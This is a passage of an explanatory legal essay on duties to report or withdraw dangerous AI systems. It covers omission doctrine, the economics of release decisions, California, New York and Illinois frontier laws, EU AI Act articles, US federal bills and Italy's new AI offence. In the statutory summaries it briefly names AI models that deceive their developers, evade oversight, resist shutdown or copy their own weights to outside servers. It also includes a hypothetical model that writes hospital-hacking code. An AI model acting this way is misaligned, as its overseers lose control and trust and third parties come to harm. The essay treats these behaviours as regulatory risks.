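# Legal duties to report or stop dangerous AI systems, and their effect on how much risky AI is built and released

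## What a duty to act is, and which behaviour it can change

A duty to act is a legal obligation to do something, whereas most legal rules only forbid things. For example, parents must feed their children, and drivers must stop after a collision. In some places, companies that build or use artificial intelligence must now act when a system turns out to be dangerous. Two kinds of duty matter for AI. A duty to report requires telling an authority about a danger or an incident within a set time. A duty to intervene requires reducing the danger oneself, for example by correcting, restricting, withdrawing or shutting down the system. A company that ignores such a duty usually risks a fine, though in Italy omitting AI safety measures can also be a crime as of 30 September 2026.

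Suppose a company releases a language model in March, after tests that found nothing alarming. In June, an engineer reading flagged conversations finds that a certain way of asking gets the model to write working code for breaking into hospital networks, and that some users have already run the code. The company could patch the model and keep quiet, warn the hospitals, tell a regulator, switch off code-writing for everybody, or take the model down and lose the income from it. A legal duty to act would determine which of these it must do. If its managers had known before the release what they would have to do, they might have decided not to release the model.

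Lawyers have a fairly developed answer about June. It is much less clear how the prospect of June affects the decision in February, and that question matters more to anyone who wants fewer dangerous systems, not just quicker repairs.

### Acts and omissions

Courts in the English-speaking world mostly don't hold people responsible for failing to act. *Rescuing the Hero* (Ashton, 2009) retells the best-known example, which a New Hampshire judge invented in the 1890s. A bystander sees a small child on a railway track and could lift it off in complete safety, but doesn't. The judge was willing to call such a man "a ruthless savage and a moral monster", but not to make him pay damages or stand trial. *Toward Tort Liability for Bad Samaritans* (Linden, 2016) quotes a century of scholarly criticism of this rule, including the words "revolting" and "inhuman". Linden, a retired Canadian judge, wants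 the rule abolished but acknowledges that it holds in most of Canada and the United States. Quebec and much of continental Europe do require easy rescues.

Ashton finds that the rule is most often defended on grounds of autonomy. The argument is that a command to rescue restricts people more than a prohibition, which leaves them free to do anything else. She cites the legal scholar George Fletcher, who complained that under such a duty circumstances determine when and how a person must act, because the duty falls on whoever happens to be nearby. Opponents of a general duty also argue that it is hard to prove that someone's inaction caused a death, and that the duty would be hard to enforce.

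In criminal law an omission is a failure to act, and courts can punish it only where some law imposes a duty to act. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US states, either the definition of the offence must make the omission enough, or some other law must impose the duty. The person must also have been "physically capable" of the missing act. The other law need not be criminal, and *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022) includes duties from contract and from tort, the law of civil wrongs. Hawaii enacted the rule almost word for word, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-203* gives the example of a building owner who recklessly failed to provide enough fire exits and was guilty of manslaughter when visitors died. So a duty that legislators meant to enforce only with damages or fines can, in principle, support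 a homicide charge.

In *Jones v. United States* (1962), a US appeals court said that "at least" four situations create a duty to act. DocMcKee's *Omissions as Acts*, an online teaching text, sets them out: a statute requires the act, the two people stand in a certain relation (such as parent and child), a contract requires the act, or someone has voluntarily taken on another's care. The list omits the situation that matters most for AI, which courts recognised separately.

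### Whoever made the danger

In the House of Lords case *Regina v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to the next room and went back to sleep. The house burned, and he got six months for arson. The legal difficulty, as Ziff (1984) explains in *A Comment on R. v. Miller*, was that Miller was unconscious when he set the fire and did nothing once he knew about it. The judges held that a person who learns that his own act has created a risk must take the steps in his power to limit it, "either himself or by calling the assistance of the fire brigade". This combines a duty to intervene with something close to a duty to report. Ziff adds that Miller had to take only reasonable steps and did not have to guarantee that the house would survive.

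American civil law has a similar rule, which Nora Freeman Engstrom described in a 2025 review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. Someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm, even if the conduct was blameless. For example, a doctor who fitted a patient with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before anyone knew its dangers must warn her once they emerge. The rule covers only types of harm that are characteristic of the conduct. Thirty-two US jurisdictions have adopted it, but courts outside Texas and West Virginia hardly ever cite it, even in cases that it fits.

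The closest precedent for the engineer's discovery is probably a German case about leather sprays. From the autumn of 1980 the manufacturer received reports of customers with coughs, fever and fluid in the lungs, some of them in intensive care. It changed the recipe and found no defect, but the reports continued. On 12 May 1981 the directors agreed to improve the warnings on the cans, commission outside tests, and consider a recall only if those tests proved a real fault. The company began the recall in September 1983, after federal health authorities had intervened. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), a judgment of Germany's highest criminal court, upheld the convictions of four managing directors, three of whom had received suspended prison terms of twelve or eighteen months. Nobody ever identified the harmful substance, but the judges thought it enough that the trial court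 had ruled out every cause other than the sprays.

The court also distinguished between the injuries. Of the 38 that followed the May meeting, ten came from cans that the firms made or sold after it, and the court treated those as harm by action. The other 28 came from cans already on their way to customers, and there the directors' crime was an omission, the failure to recall them. A model that runs on the company's own servers looks more like the ten cans, because every answer it gives after the engineer's discovery is arguably something the company is still doing. Copies that users have downloaded are more like the 28. The line between action and omission isn't always this easy to draw. *Liability for Nonfeasance*, a comparative study, gives the example of a driver who doesn't brake in time, which could be described as driving into somebody or as failing to stop.

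All this puts a developer (the company that designs a model or places it on the market) in a different position from a passer-by at a drowning. The passer-by didn't cause the danger or choose to be there, whereas the developer chose to release the model, earns money from it, and may hold the records that show what the model is doing. Fletcher's complaint about circumstances is therefore much weaker here. A developer can also count the duty as one of the costs of releasing a model beforehand, while a passer-by has little chance to arrange his life around a duty to rescue (although William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1978 that would-be rescuers do some of this planning too).

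The comparison is difficult because the hospital attacks depend on the free choices of users, whereas the German judges noted that none of the injured customers had misused the spray. In *Yania v. Bigan*, a 1959 case that Ashton recounts, a man drowned after another man taunted him into jumping into a deep trench. A Pennsylvania court found no duty to help because the dead man had been responsible for his own jump. Linden describes a 2006 decision of the Canadian Supreme Court that a party host owed no duty to a person whom a drunken guest hit on the way home. The same court left room for duties on businesses that serve the public, and commercial hosts do owe them. A company that sells access to a model is more like a bar than a party host. But unless a statute states the duty outright, a court would have to accept that analogy and then decide whether break-ins at hospitals are a characteristic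 risk of releasing a general-purpose model.

Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, argue that the whole category is a mistake, and that duties arising from earlier risky conduct are just part of the ordinary duty to take reasonable care under negligence law. On their view, a developer that releases a model and then ignores the warning signs has been careless in its conduct as a whole. A new AI statute would then add deadlines, an authority to notify and penalties to an existing obligation.

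### Reporting and intervening beside the other tools

Bans, licences and liability are also meant to control dangerous activities, and they are easier to compare when all are applied to the same one. Hylton (2006), in *Duty in Tort Law*, gives the example of a lion in a back garden. Its owner is strictly liable, meaning he must pay for harm whether or not he was careless, so a perfect cage is no defence. Some courts require only reasonable care from a zoo, because the public benefits a good deal from zoos. The other rows of the table extend his example.

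| Rule | The lion's owner | The company with the model | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | may not keep a lion | may not release a model of this kind | before the activity |
| Licence | needs a permit and an inspected cage | needs an authority's approval to release | before the activity |
| Strict liability | pays for the bite | pays for the hospitals' losses | after harm |
| Duty to report | phones the police when the lion gets out | tells an authority what the engineer found | once a danger or incident triggers it |
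| Duty to intervene | gets the lion back into its cage | patches, restricts or withdraws the model | once a danger or incident triggers it |

Either duty to act allows anyone to keep a lion. The duty takes effect only when a particular fact or state of knowledge, called its trigger, arises, which can happen well before anyone is hurt.

A report informs an authority of a danger without removing it, so reporting places little burden on the company, apart from whatever the authority does next. Intervening can mean the company loses its product. American rescue statutes also differ in whether they require reporting or intervention. In Ashton's list, Massachusetts and Rhode Island require people to report certain crimes, while Vermont and Minnesota require reasonable assistance. Quebec accepts either help in person or a call for help.

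A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone with suitable computers can then run) can't recall the copies, so reporting the danger may be nearly all it can still do. If courts punish people only for omitting acts they were capable of, a duty to withdraw dangerous systems has the least effect on the releases that are hardest to undo. Legislators could require developers to release only models they can withdraw, but that would come close to banning the publication of weights.

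### How carefully, and how much

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguished the level of care from the activity level, and most of the later economics of accidents relies on this distinction. A driver can lower the chance of hitting a pedestrian by driving each mile more carefully, which raises her level of care, or by driving fewer miles, which lowers her activity level.

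A legal rule can lead people to take proper care but still do too much of a risky activity. Suppose a mile of careful driving causes an average of ten cents' worth of harm to pedestrians, and a trip is worth four cents a mile to the driver after petrol and the bother of driving carefully. Under a negligence rule, she pays only if she was careless, so she drives carefully and takes the trip, at a net loss of six cents a mile to everyone together. Under strict liability, she would expect to pay the ten cents even if she was careful, so she would stay at home. Shavell concludes that people who face a negligence rule take proper care but drive too much. He assumes that drivers weigh expected gains and losses rationally and that courts can tell who took due care, neither of which is quite true.

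For AI, the level of care covers testing, safeguards and monitoring, while the activity level is how many risky systems companies build, release or use. The two are harder to separate than they are for cars. A company that offers its model to two hundred vetted customers instead of the public has taken a precaution and also reduced its risky activity, but a count of releases would not show that reduction.

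A duty to act resembles a rule about care, except that obeying it can be expensive. A company that reacts promptly in June has met its duty, and others bear any harm that still occurs, as they do with the careful driver. By Shavell's logic, the duty would hardly change the February decision if obeying it cost little. But managers who see a one-in-ten chance of having to withdraw a model must count a tenth of the cost of withdrawal against releasing it. This gives a duty to intervene some of the effect of a tax on release, and a duty to report less of that effect.

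### Four possible responses

With the June duty in view, the company could respond in any of four ways, or in several at once.

1. It acts sooner on danger. The engineer's finding reaches the managers that afternoon and the patch goes out the same week.
2. It does less of the activity. It cancels the release, delays it, or gives the model to fewer people.
3. It looks less for danger. If the duty begins with knowledge, the cheapest way to avoid it is to stop reading flagged conversations.
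4. It reports too much. It sends the authority every oddity, and the hospital case sits somewhere in the pile.

Legislators want companies to act sooner when a system is dangerous. Companies may also build and release fewer systems, which is good only if the ones they abandon would have done more harm than good. A company might also drop a useful medical tool. Looking less for dangers and reporting too much can leave the public worse off than if there were no duty.

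A criminal penalty might strengthen all of these, mostly because the threat of prison falls on particular people, while a company can pay a fine. In the leather-spray case, the German court held that each director had to do everything possible and reasonable to bring about a recall, and that a director who never tried couldn't plead that the others would have outvoted him. This gives people a strong reason to speak up early, but also a reason to veto a release, because the profits go to shareholders while the manager who signed risks prison.

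The same fear may discourage people from running a test, because a prosecutor could later use a worrying result as evidence. How far avoiding the test protects them depends on what triggers the duty. The *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. Where an offence extends to what a person should have been aware of, he may be convicted because he failed to look. The fear also leads lawyers to file reports when in doubt, since a needless report takes an hour of their time and a missing one could send somebody to prison for a year.

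These responses are hard to tell apart from outside a company. A regulator that receives twice as many reports may be learning about dangers sooner, or the extra reports may be useless. If reports stop coming, it can't easily know whether companies released fewer risky models or stopped checking the ones they had.

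## The duties that AI developers and deployers are under in 2026

If the engineer had made her discovery in California in June 2026, her company would probably not have had to report it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but that doesn't seem to cover a handful of hospital break-ins by people who asked a model for code and ran it themselves. In the European Union, the same company might have had to tell an authority within two days. The laws differ in who has the duty, what triggers it, who receives the report and how soon, whether anyone must also stop the danger, and what happens to a company that does nothing.

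### Three American states

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It treats four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if someone dies or suffers injury
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, again if it leads to death or injury
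- deception by a model that gets round its developer's controls, outside tests meant to provoke it

A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must also come from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks or serious crimes that a system commits on its own, or from a system escaping human control. The law probably doesn't cover the hospital attacks, because people carried them out and they were on a small scale.

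The reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a developer to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. The section doesn't require the developer to repair the model or take it offline. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office will produce only anonymised totals, once a year from January 2027. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how many incidents companies reported in the law's first year.

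A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must file the same report, but this penalty doesn't apply to them.

California indirectly imposes something like a duty to intervene. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and they face the same penalty if they don't follow it. So if a company's framework says it will withdraw a model under certain conditions, it must do so when those conditions are met. Companies that promise less have fewer obligations, which presumably gives them a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

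New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers much the same companies and incidents as California's law. Its final version, set out in the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that one has, so a company can't gain time by putting off its conclusion. Reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger matches California's almost word for word, and both states rely on civil penalties.

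Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day and sets the same 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines. Developers report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the penalties are again civil. From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, but does not judge whether the models are safe.

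California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts when the company discovers the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and in early October told the police, who complained about the delay of roughly two months. If the tip had been a critical safety incident, which it probably wasn't, the 15 days would have started only in late September.

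### The European Union

The EU AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

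An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" suggests that the duty still covers the hospital case, where a human hacker comes between the model and the harm. A Code of Practice gives its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

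Article 55 also obliges developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. This duty applies whether or not an incident has occurred, and it doesn't specify what a company must do after one. The Act leaves it to the authorities to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

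The Act places further duties on deployers of high-risk systems. A deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its own professional activity, such as an employer that uses software to rank job applicants. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. It must also tell the developer and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. The employer might have to take these steps if a recruiter noticed that the software put nearly everyone over fifty at the bottom.

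If a developer has reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and warn the deployers. If it learns that the system is dangerous, it must also investigate at once and inform the authorities. Under Article 73, the developer must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it finds a likely link to its system, and at the latest 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must also investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

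The high-risk rules do not yet protect job applicants in 2026. They were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

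Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, which the delay did not affect in the same way. In practice, though, it can hardly apply before the postponed rules do, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed.

### A federal bill that counts near misses

No federal statute in the United States requires AI developers to report dangerous incidents as such. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would create that duty. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce would decide which developers and models it covers, giving weight to what the models can do. A covered developer would have to report "reportable activity" to the Secretary within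 seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that it had occurred, or sooner if the danger was imminent or continuing.

The bill's list of reportable activity is much wider than California's, because many of the items don't require anyone to have suffered harm. It includes a model trying to evade oversight or resist shutdown, the theft of weights, and a model showing unprompted that it can speed up AI research in ways with serious security implications. Capabilities alone are also reportable if they could materially help people attack critical infrastructure or build weapons of mass destruction. If the Secretary had designated the engineer's company, it would therefore almost certainly have had to report, and the duty could have arisen before any user ran the code. Behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it is exempt, unless it indicates how the model would behave in ordinary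 use.

The near-miss clause covers an incident that was reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk, and did not happen only because of something unrelated to the developer's safeguards. The bill's examples of such causes are the conduct of a third party, a user's lack of skill or intent, and "other fortuity". Suppose an unmonitored agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had access to its own weights and was likely to copy them to an outside server, but another company happened to have shut the server down that week. The developer would have to report this. If the developer's own access controls had removed the danger, the clause would not apply.

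Moran's definition of a near miss is narrower than the usual one. In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in training and testing advanced agents. As Hoefer explains, the guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one, whatever prevented it. Moran's definition spares companies from reporting each time a safeguard works, which should reduce paperwork, but it also means the government wouldn't learn which safeguards stop the most problems.

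The bill would protect a developer that files a report. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. There are exceptions for dealing with the danger itself and for enforcing the reporting duty. A victim or prosecutor could still bring a case over the incident using evidence from other sources.

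The civil penalty is up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation is a separate offence. A report thirty days late could in principle cost the developer $60 million, far more than California's maximum for a single violation. But while the developer has to describe what it is doing to reduce the risk, it has no obligation to reduce it.

### The duties side by side

| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger | Who receives the report | Deadline | Must they also stop the danger? | Sanction | Applies from |
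| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | frontier developers | discovery of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | no | civil penalty up to $1 million per violation (large developers) | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | frontier developers | determination or reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred | office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | no | civil penalty | 1 January 2027 |
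| Illinois, SB 315 | frontier developers | critical safety incident | emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | no | civil penalty | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, Article 55 | developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | serious incident | AI Office | without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | only a standing duty to reduce systemic risks | fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
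| EU, Article 73 | developers of high-risk systems | serious incident with a likely link to the system | national authority, or the AI Office for some developers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | yes, by corrective action | fine | in practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU, Article 20 | developers of high-risk systems | reason to think the system breaks the Act, or knowledge that it is dangerous | deployers; authorities if it is dangerous | immediately | yes: correct, withdraw, disable or recall | fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
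| EU, Article 26 | deployers of high-risk systems | reason to think the system is dangerous | developer and national authority | without undue delay | yes: suspend use | fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| US, Moran bill | developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates | knowledge or reasonable belief that reportable activity has occurred | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | no | civil penalty up to $2 million, per day if continuing | not law |

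Three of the seven enacted duties require a company to deal with a particular danger as well as report it. All three are European, and none has practical effect before December 2027. Article 55 partly requires companies to deal with dangers, through its general duty to reduce risk. The three American laws require only a report, apart from anything a company has promised in its own framework.

None of the eight duties carries a criminal penalty. Omitting AI safety measures is an offence under Article 437-bis of Italy's national criminal law, but the EU AI Act contains no similar offence.

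Of these laws, only SB 53 and Article 55 apply in December 2026, and hardly any company was under a duty to withdraw a risky model that year. Duties to intervene are mainly what discourage release, so we can learn only a limited amount about release decisions from these laws so far. If companies released fewer risky models in 2026, it would be hard to attribute the drop to a duty to withdraw them.

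### Bills that would let the government stop a model

Congress has many other proposals. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from late November 2026, mentions bipartisan bills on incident reporting, audits and the shutdown of dangerous systems, none of which had become law. Most of the stronger proposals would let officials order a developer to stop a model, but the developer wouldn't have to act on its own discovery, as it must under Article 20.

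Of the federal bills, the FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws. Introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925 and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, it provides for independent audits, incident reporting and duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said it would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By November, Trahan was instead preparing a version with wider incident reporting that would override only weaker state laws, and her Republican co-author had not signed on, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

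*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December, names the revised FRONTIER Act and two newer measures as the three serious frontier bills, leaving out Moran's. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and it was still a discussion draft two weeks later. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the bill's other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

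Other proposals differ mainly in who would decide and when:

- A July bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported.
- The American AI Security Act, from November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before its release, with a possible extension of another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.
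- A private draft by Anthropic would let only the Department of Commerce stop a model, and only by persuading a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the threshold as a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

All the bills before Congress, including Moran's, will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a House and Senate that, as Lau and colleagues note, Democrats will control.

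Meanwhile the White House has made demands without a new statute. Hoefer recounts that in October its Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. The declaration nominally creates both a duty to report and a duty to intervene, but the agencies' guidance that followed is voluntary, so a court couldn't fine companies for breaching it. Companies may well comply under political pressure, for fear of what the government could do to them in other ways.

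### Twenty other jurisdictions

Outside the United States and the EU, enforceable duties are rare. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions where no frontier developer has its headquarters. The EU was one of the twenty, and the United States and China were outside the sample. The researchers were looking for four elements of a reporting duty:

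1. an addressee, the body that receives the report
2. a trigger, the harm that activates the duty
3. a timeframe
4. a consequence for failing to report

They argue that authorities can't enforce a duty in practice if any of the four is missing.

A database covering twenty jurisdictions contains 27 operative provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting. It also contains 78 entries for confirmed absences, each recorded only after a completed search. The 78 is a count of entries, not of countries that lack a rule. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of any kind for general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have only the duties that EU law imposes.

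Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence for noncompliance, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of the three are in the EU's AI Act. They are Article 73 and an addition to the Act under which some developers' reports go directly to the AI Office. The third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report harmful events involving generative AI in the judiciary. South Korea has a binding AI statute with duties for developers, but its only incident-reporting rule is in voluntary guidance for financial companies.

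Nine of the 27 provisions address developers. Only three of those nine are binding, and all three are European. Schwab and colleagues describe the three as in force. That is formally correct, but after the delay, Article 55 is probably the only one with any practical effect. Elsewhere the duty tends to fall on banks, online platforms or public bodies, because governments have often reused reporting channels set up under older rules. In India, for example, some AI-assisted attacks fall under an existing six-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents. Reusing a channel is quick, but an AI failure that involves no data breach, outage or suspicious payment may not trigger the duty to report.

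India has also left out penalties on purpose. Its guidelines for a national AI incident database separate reporting from punishment, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a tolerant approach so that firms would disclose problems early. Schwab and colleagues consider a duty defective if breaching it has no consequence, while the Indian drafters evidently thought the threat of penalties would make people less forthcoming. The mapping doesn't show which view is right, because it covers the provisions' contents and not how many reports they produce.

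California's law has all four elements, an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a penalty, at least for large developers. Article 55 has no fixed deadline, and only the Code of Practice supplies one. But a duty with all four elements can still fail to cover a danger. Under California's law, the engineer's company would probably have had nothing to report.

### When a false report is a crime

A person who lies in a report can go to prison, although none of these duties itself carries a prison sentence. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, even if the statement isn't made under oath. The maximum sentence is normally five years. Moran's bill would require each report to give the date of discovery. A compliance manager who knew that an engineer had raised the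 alarm on 2 June, but wrote "20 June" to make a late report look punctual, could be prosecuted under section 1001. The lateness alone would bring only a civil penalty, and an honest mistake about the date would not be a crime.

A false report to a state is not ordinarily a federal offence, but it may be a state one. In New York, knowingly filing a written document with false information at a public office is a misdemeanour, and a felony if the filer meant to defraud the state. A developer may also be able to meet its California duty by reporting to the federal government, because SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The developer would then be making its statements to a federal agency. New York has a similar arrangement but requires the developer to send the state a copy.

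Section 1001 covers some silence as well as lies. It applies to anyone who conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts have generally required a legal duty to disclose the fact. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court threw out an official's convictions for concealment because no rule had required him to volunteer the information. A federal reporting law would create such a duty. Managers who schemed to hide an incident might then commit a crime, even if the reporting law itself carried only civil penalties. Simply missing the reporting deadline would not be enough.

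Some legislators want to make executives' personal liability more explicit. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a charter for AI companies that would require executives to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is a framework and not yet a bill. Under it, an executive who knowingly signed a false certificate could go to prison even if nobody had been hurt.

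Moran's bill may make it harder to prosecute a company for lying in its report, perhaps by accident. It bars the use of a report as evidence in any criminal case against the developer that submitted it, with no express exception for false statements. Read literally, that would prevent prosecutors from using a false report to prove that the company lied. The Secretary could still fine the company under the reporting law. Prosecutors might also still be able to use the report against the manager who wrote it, because the protection covers the developer and doesn't mention its employees.

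## Italy's criminal offence of omitting AI safety measures

Since 30 September 2026, people in Italy can go to prison for leaving safeguards out of certain AI systems. The government created the offence, Article 437-bis of the Penal Code, through Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September. The article requires safeguards but not reporting, so a developer that builds in the right protections and later keeps quiet about a danger doesn't break it, though it may break other laws.

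The AI bill that the government presented to Parliament in 2024 already instructed the government to create offences for failing to adopt or update safety measures, according to an opinion by the Senate's Justice Committee. Parliament passed the bill in September 2025. The government approved a draft decree on 10 June 2026, sent it to Parliament for comment and approved a revised version on 4 August. The government placed the new article directly after Article 437, which punishes people who deliberately leave out equipment meant to prevent accidents at work.

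The June draft covered failing to adopt safeguards but no longer mentioned failing to update them, and published summaries of the final article don't mention it either. Suppose a developer takes every sensible precaution before release, later learns that one doesn't work, and doesn't fix it. A prosecutor could argue that a patch is a safeguard the developer has failed to adopt. The defence would answer that the article covers designing, training, producing and marketing a system, and that the developer had finished all of these, though that answer is weaker if the developer is still selling copies.

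### The elements of the offence

*In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an article in the online newspaper Open, suggests asking which system is involved, what the person did or failed to do, and what danger resulted. A court must also consider the person's state of mind.

The offence covers only systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. *Intelligenza artificiale* (Rinaldini, 2026), an article in an Italian criminal law journal, explains the limits of that class. AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if EU law requires an outside safety assessment of the product. A system for one of the Act's sensitive uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it hardly influences the decision. However, such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people.

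Only people who design, train, produce or market such a system, or use it professionally, can commit the offence. The explanatory notes in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), which contains the June draft, list importers and distributors as well as developers and deployers.

Developers can commit the offence by omitting technical measures suited to preventing malfunctions or changes in how the system works, or by omitting human oversight. According to Open, oversight measures must let a person monitor the system, recognise anomalies and, if necessary, correct its output or stop it. Deployers can commit the offence only by omitting human oversight.

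The omission must also endanger somebody's life, public or individual safety, or the security of the state, though nobody has to suffer actual harm. In practice this requirement excludes many high-risk systems. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants, for example, can ruin careers without endangering anyone's life. The newspaper Domani (2026) illustrates the deployer's duty with a bank that uses AI in an important decision process and must organise human supervision. But it's hard to see how a refused loan would endanger the applicant's safety, so a bank that neglected supervision would be much more likely to be fined under the AI Act than prosecuted.

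Developers commit the offence if they act intentionally or with gross negligence (a particularly serious lack of care or skill). Deployers commit it only if they omit the oversight intentionally. It's less clear whether someone who acts intentionally must also know about the danger. The government's notes describe danger as a condition for punishment, and under Italian law such a condition can be met even if the offender didn't want it. Rinaldini treats danger as part of the offence, so the intention would normally have to cover the danger too. A manager who knowingly drops a safeguard because he sincerely thinks it superfluous might be guilty of the intentional offence on the first reading, but on the second he would be guilty only if his mistake was grossly negligent.

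### Penalties for people and companies

The sentence depends on the conduct and what it endangered. For gross negligence, the court reduces the developer's sentence by a sixth to a third, which gives the ranges in the second row.

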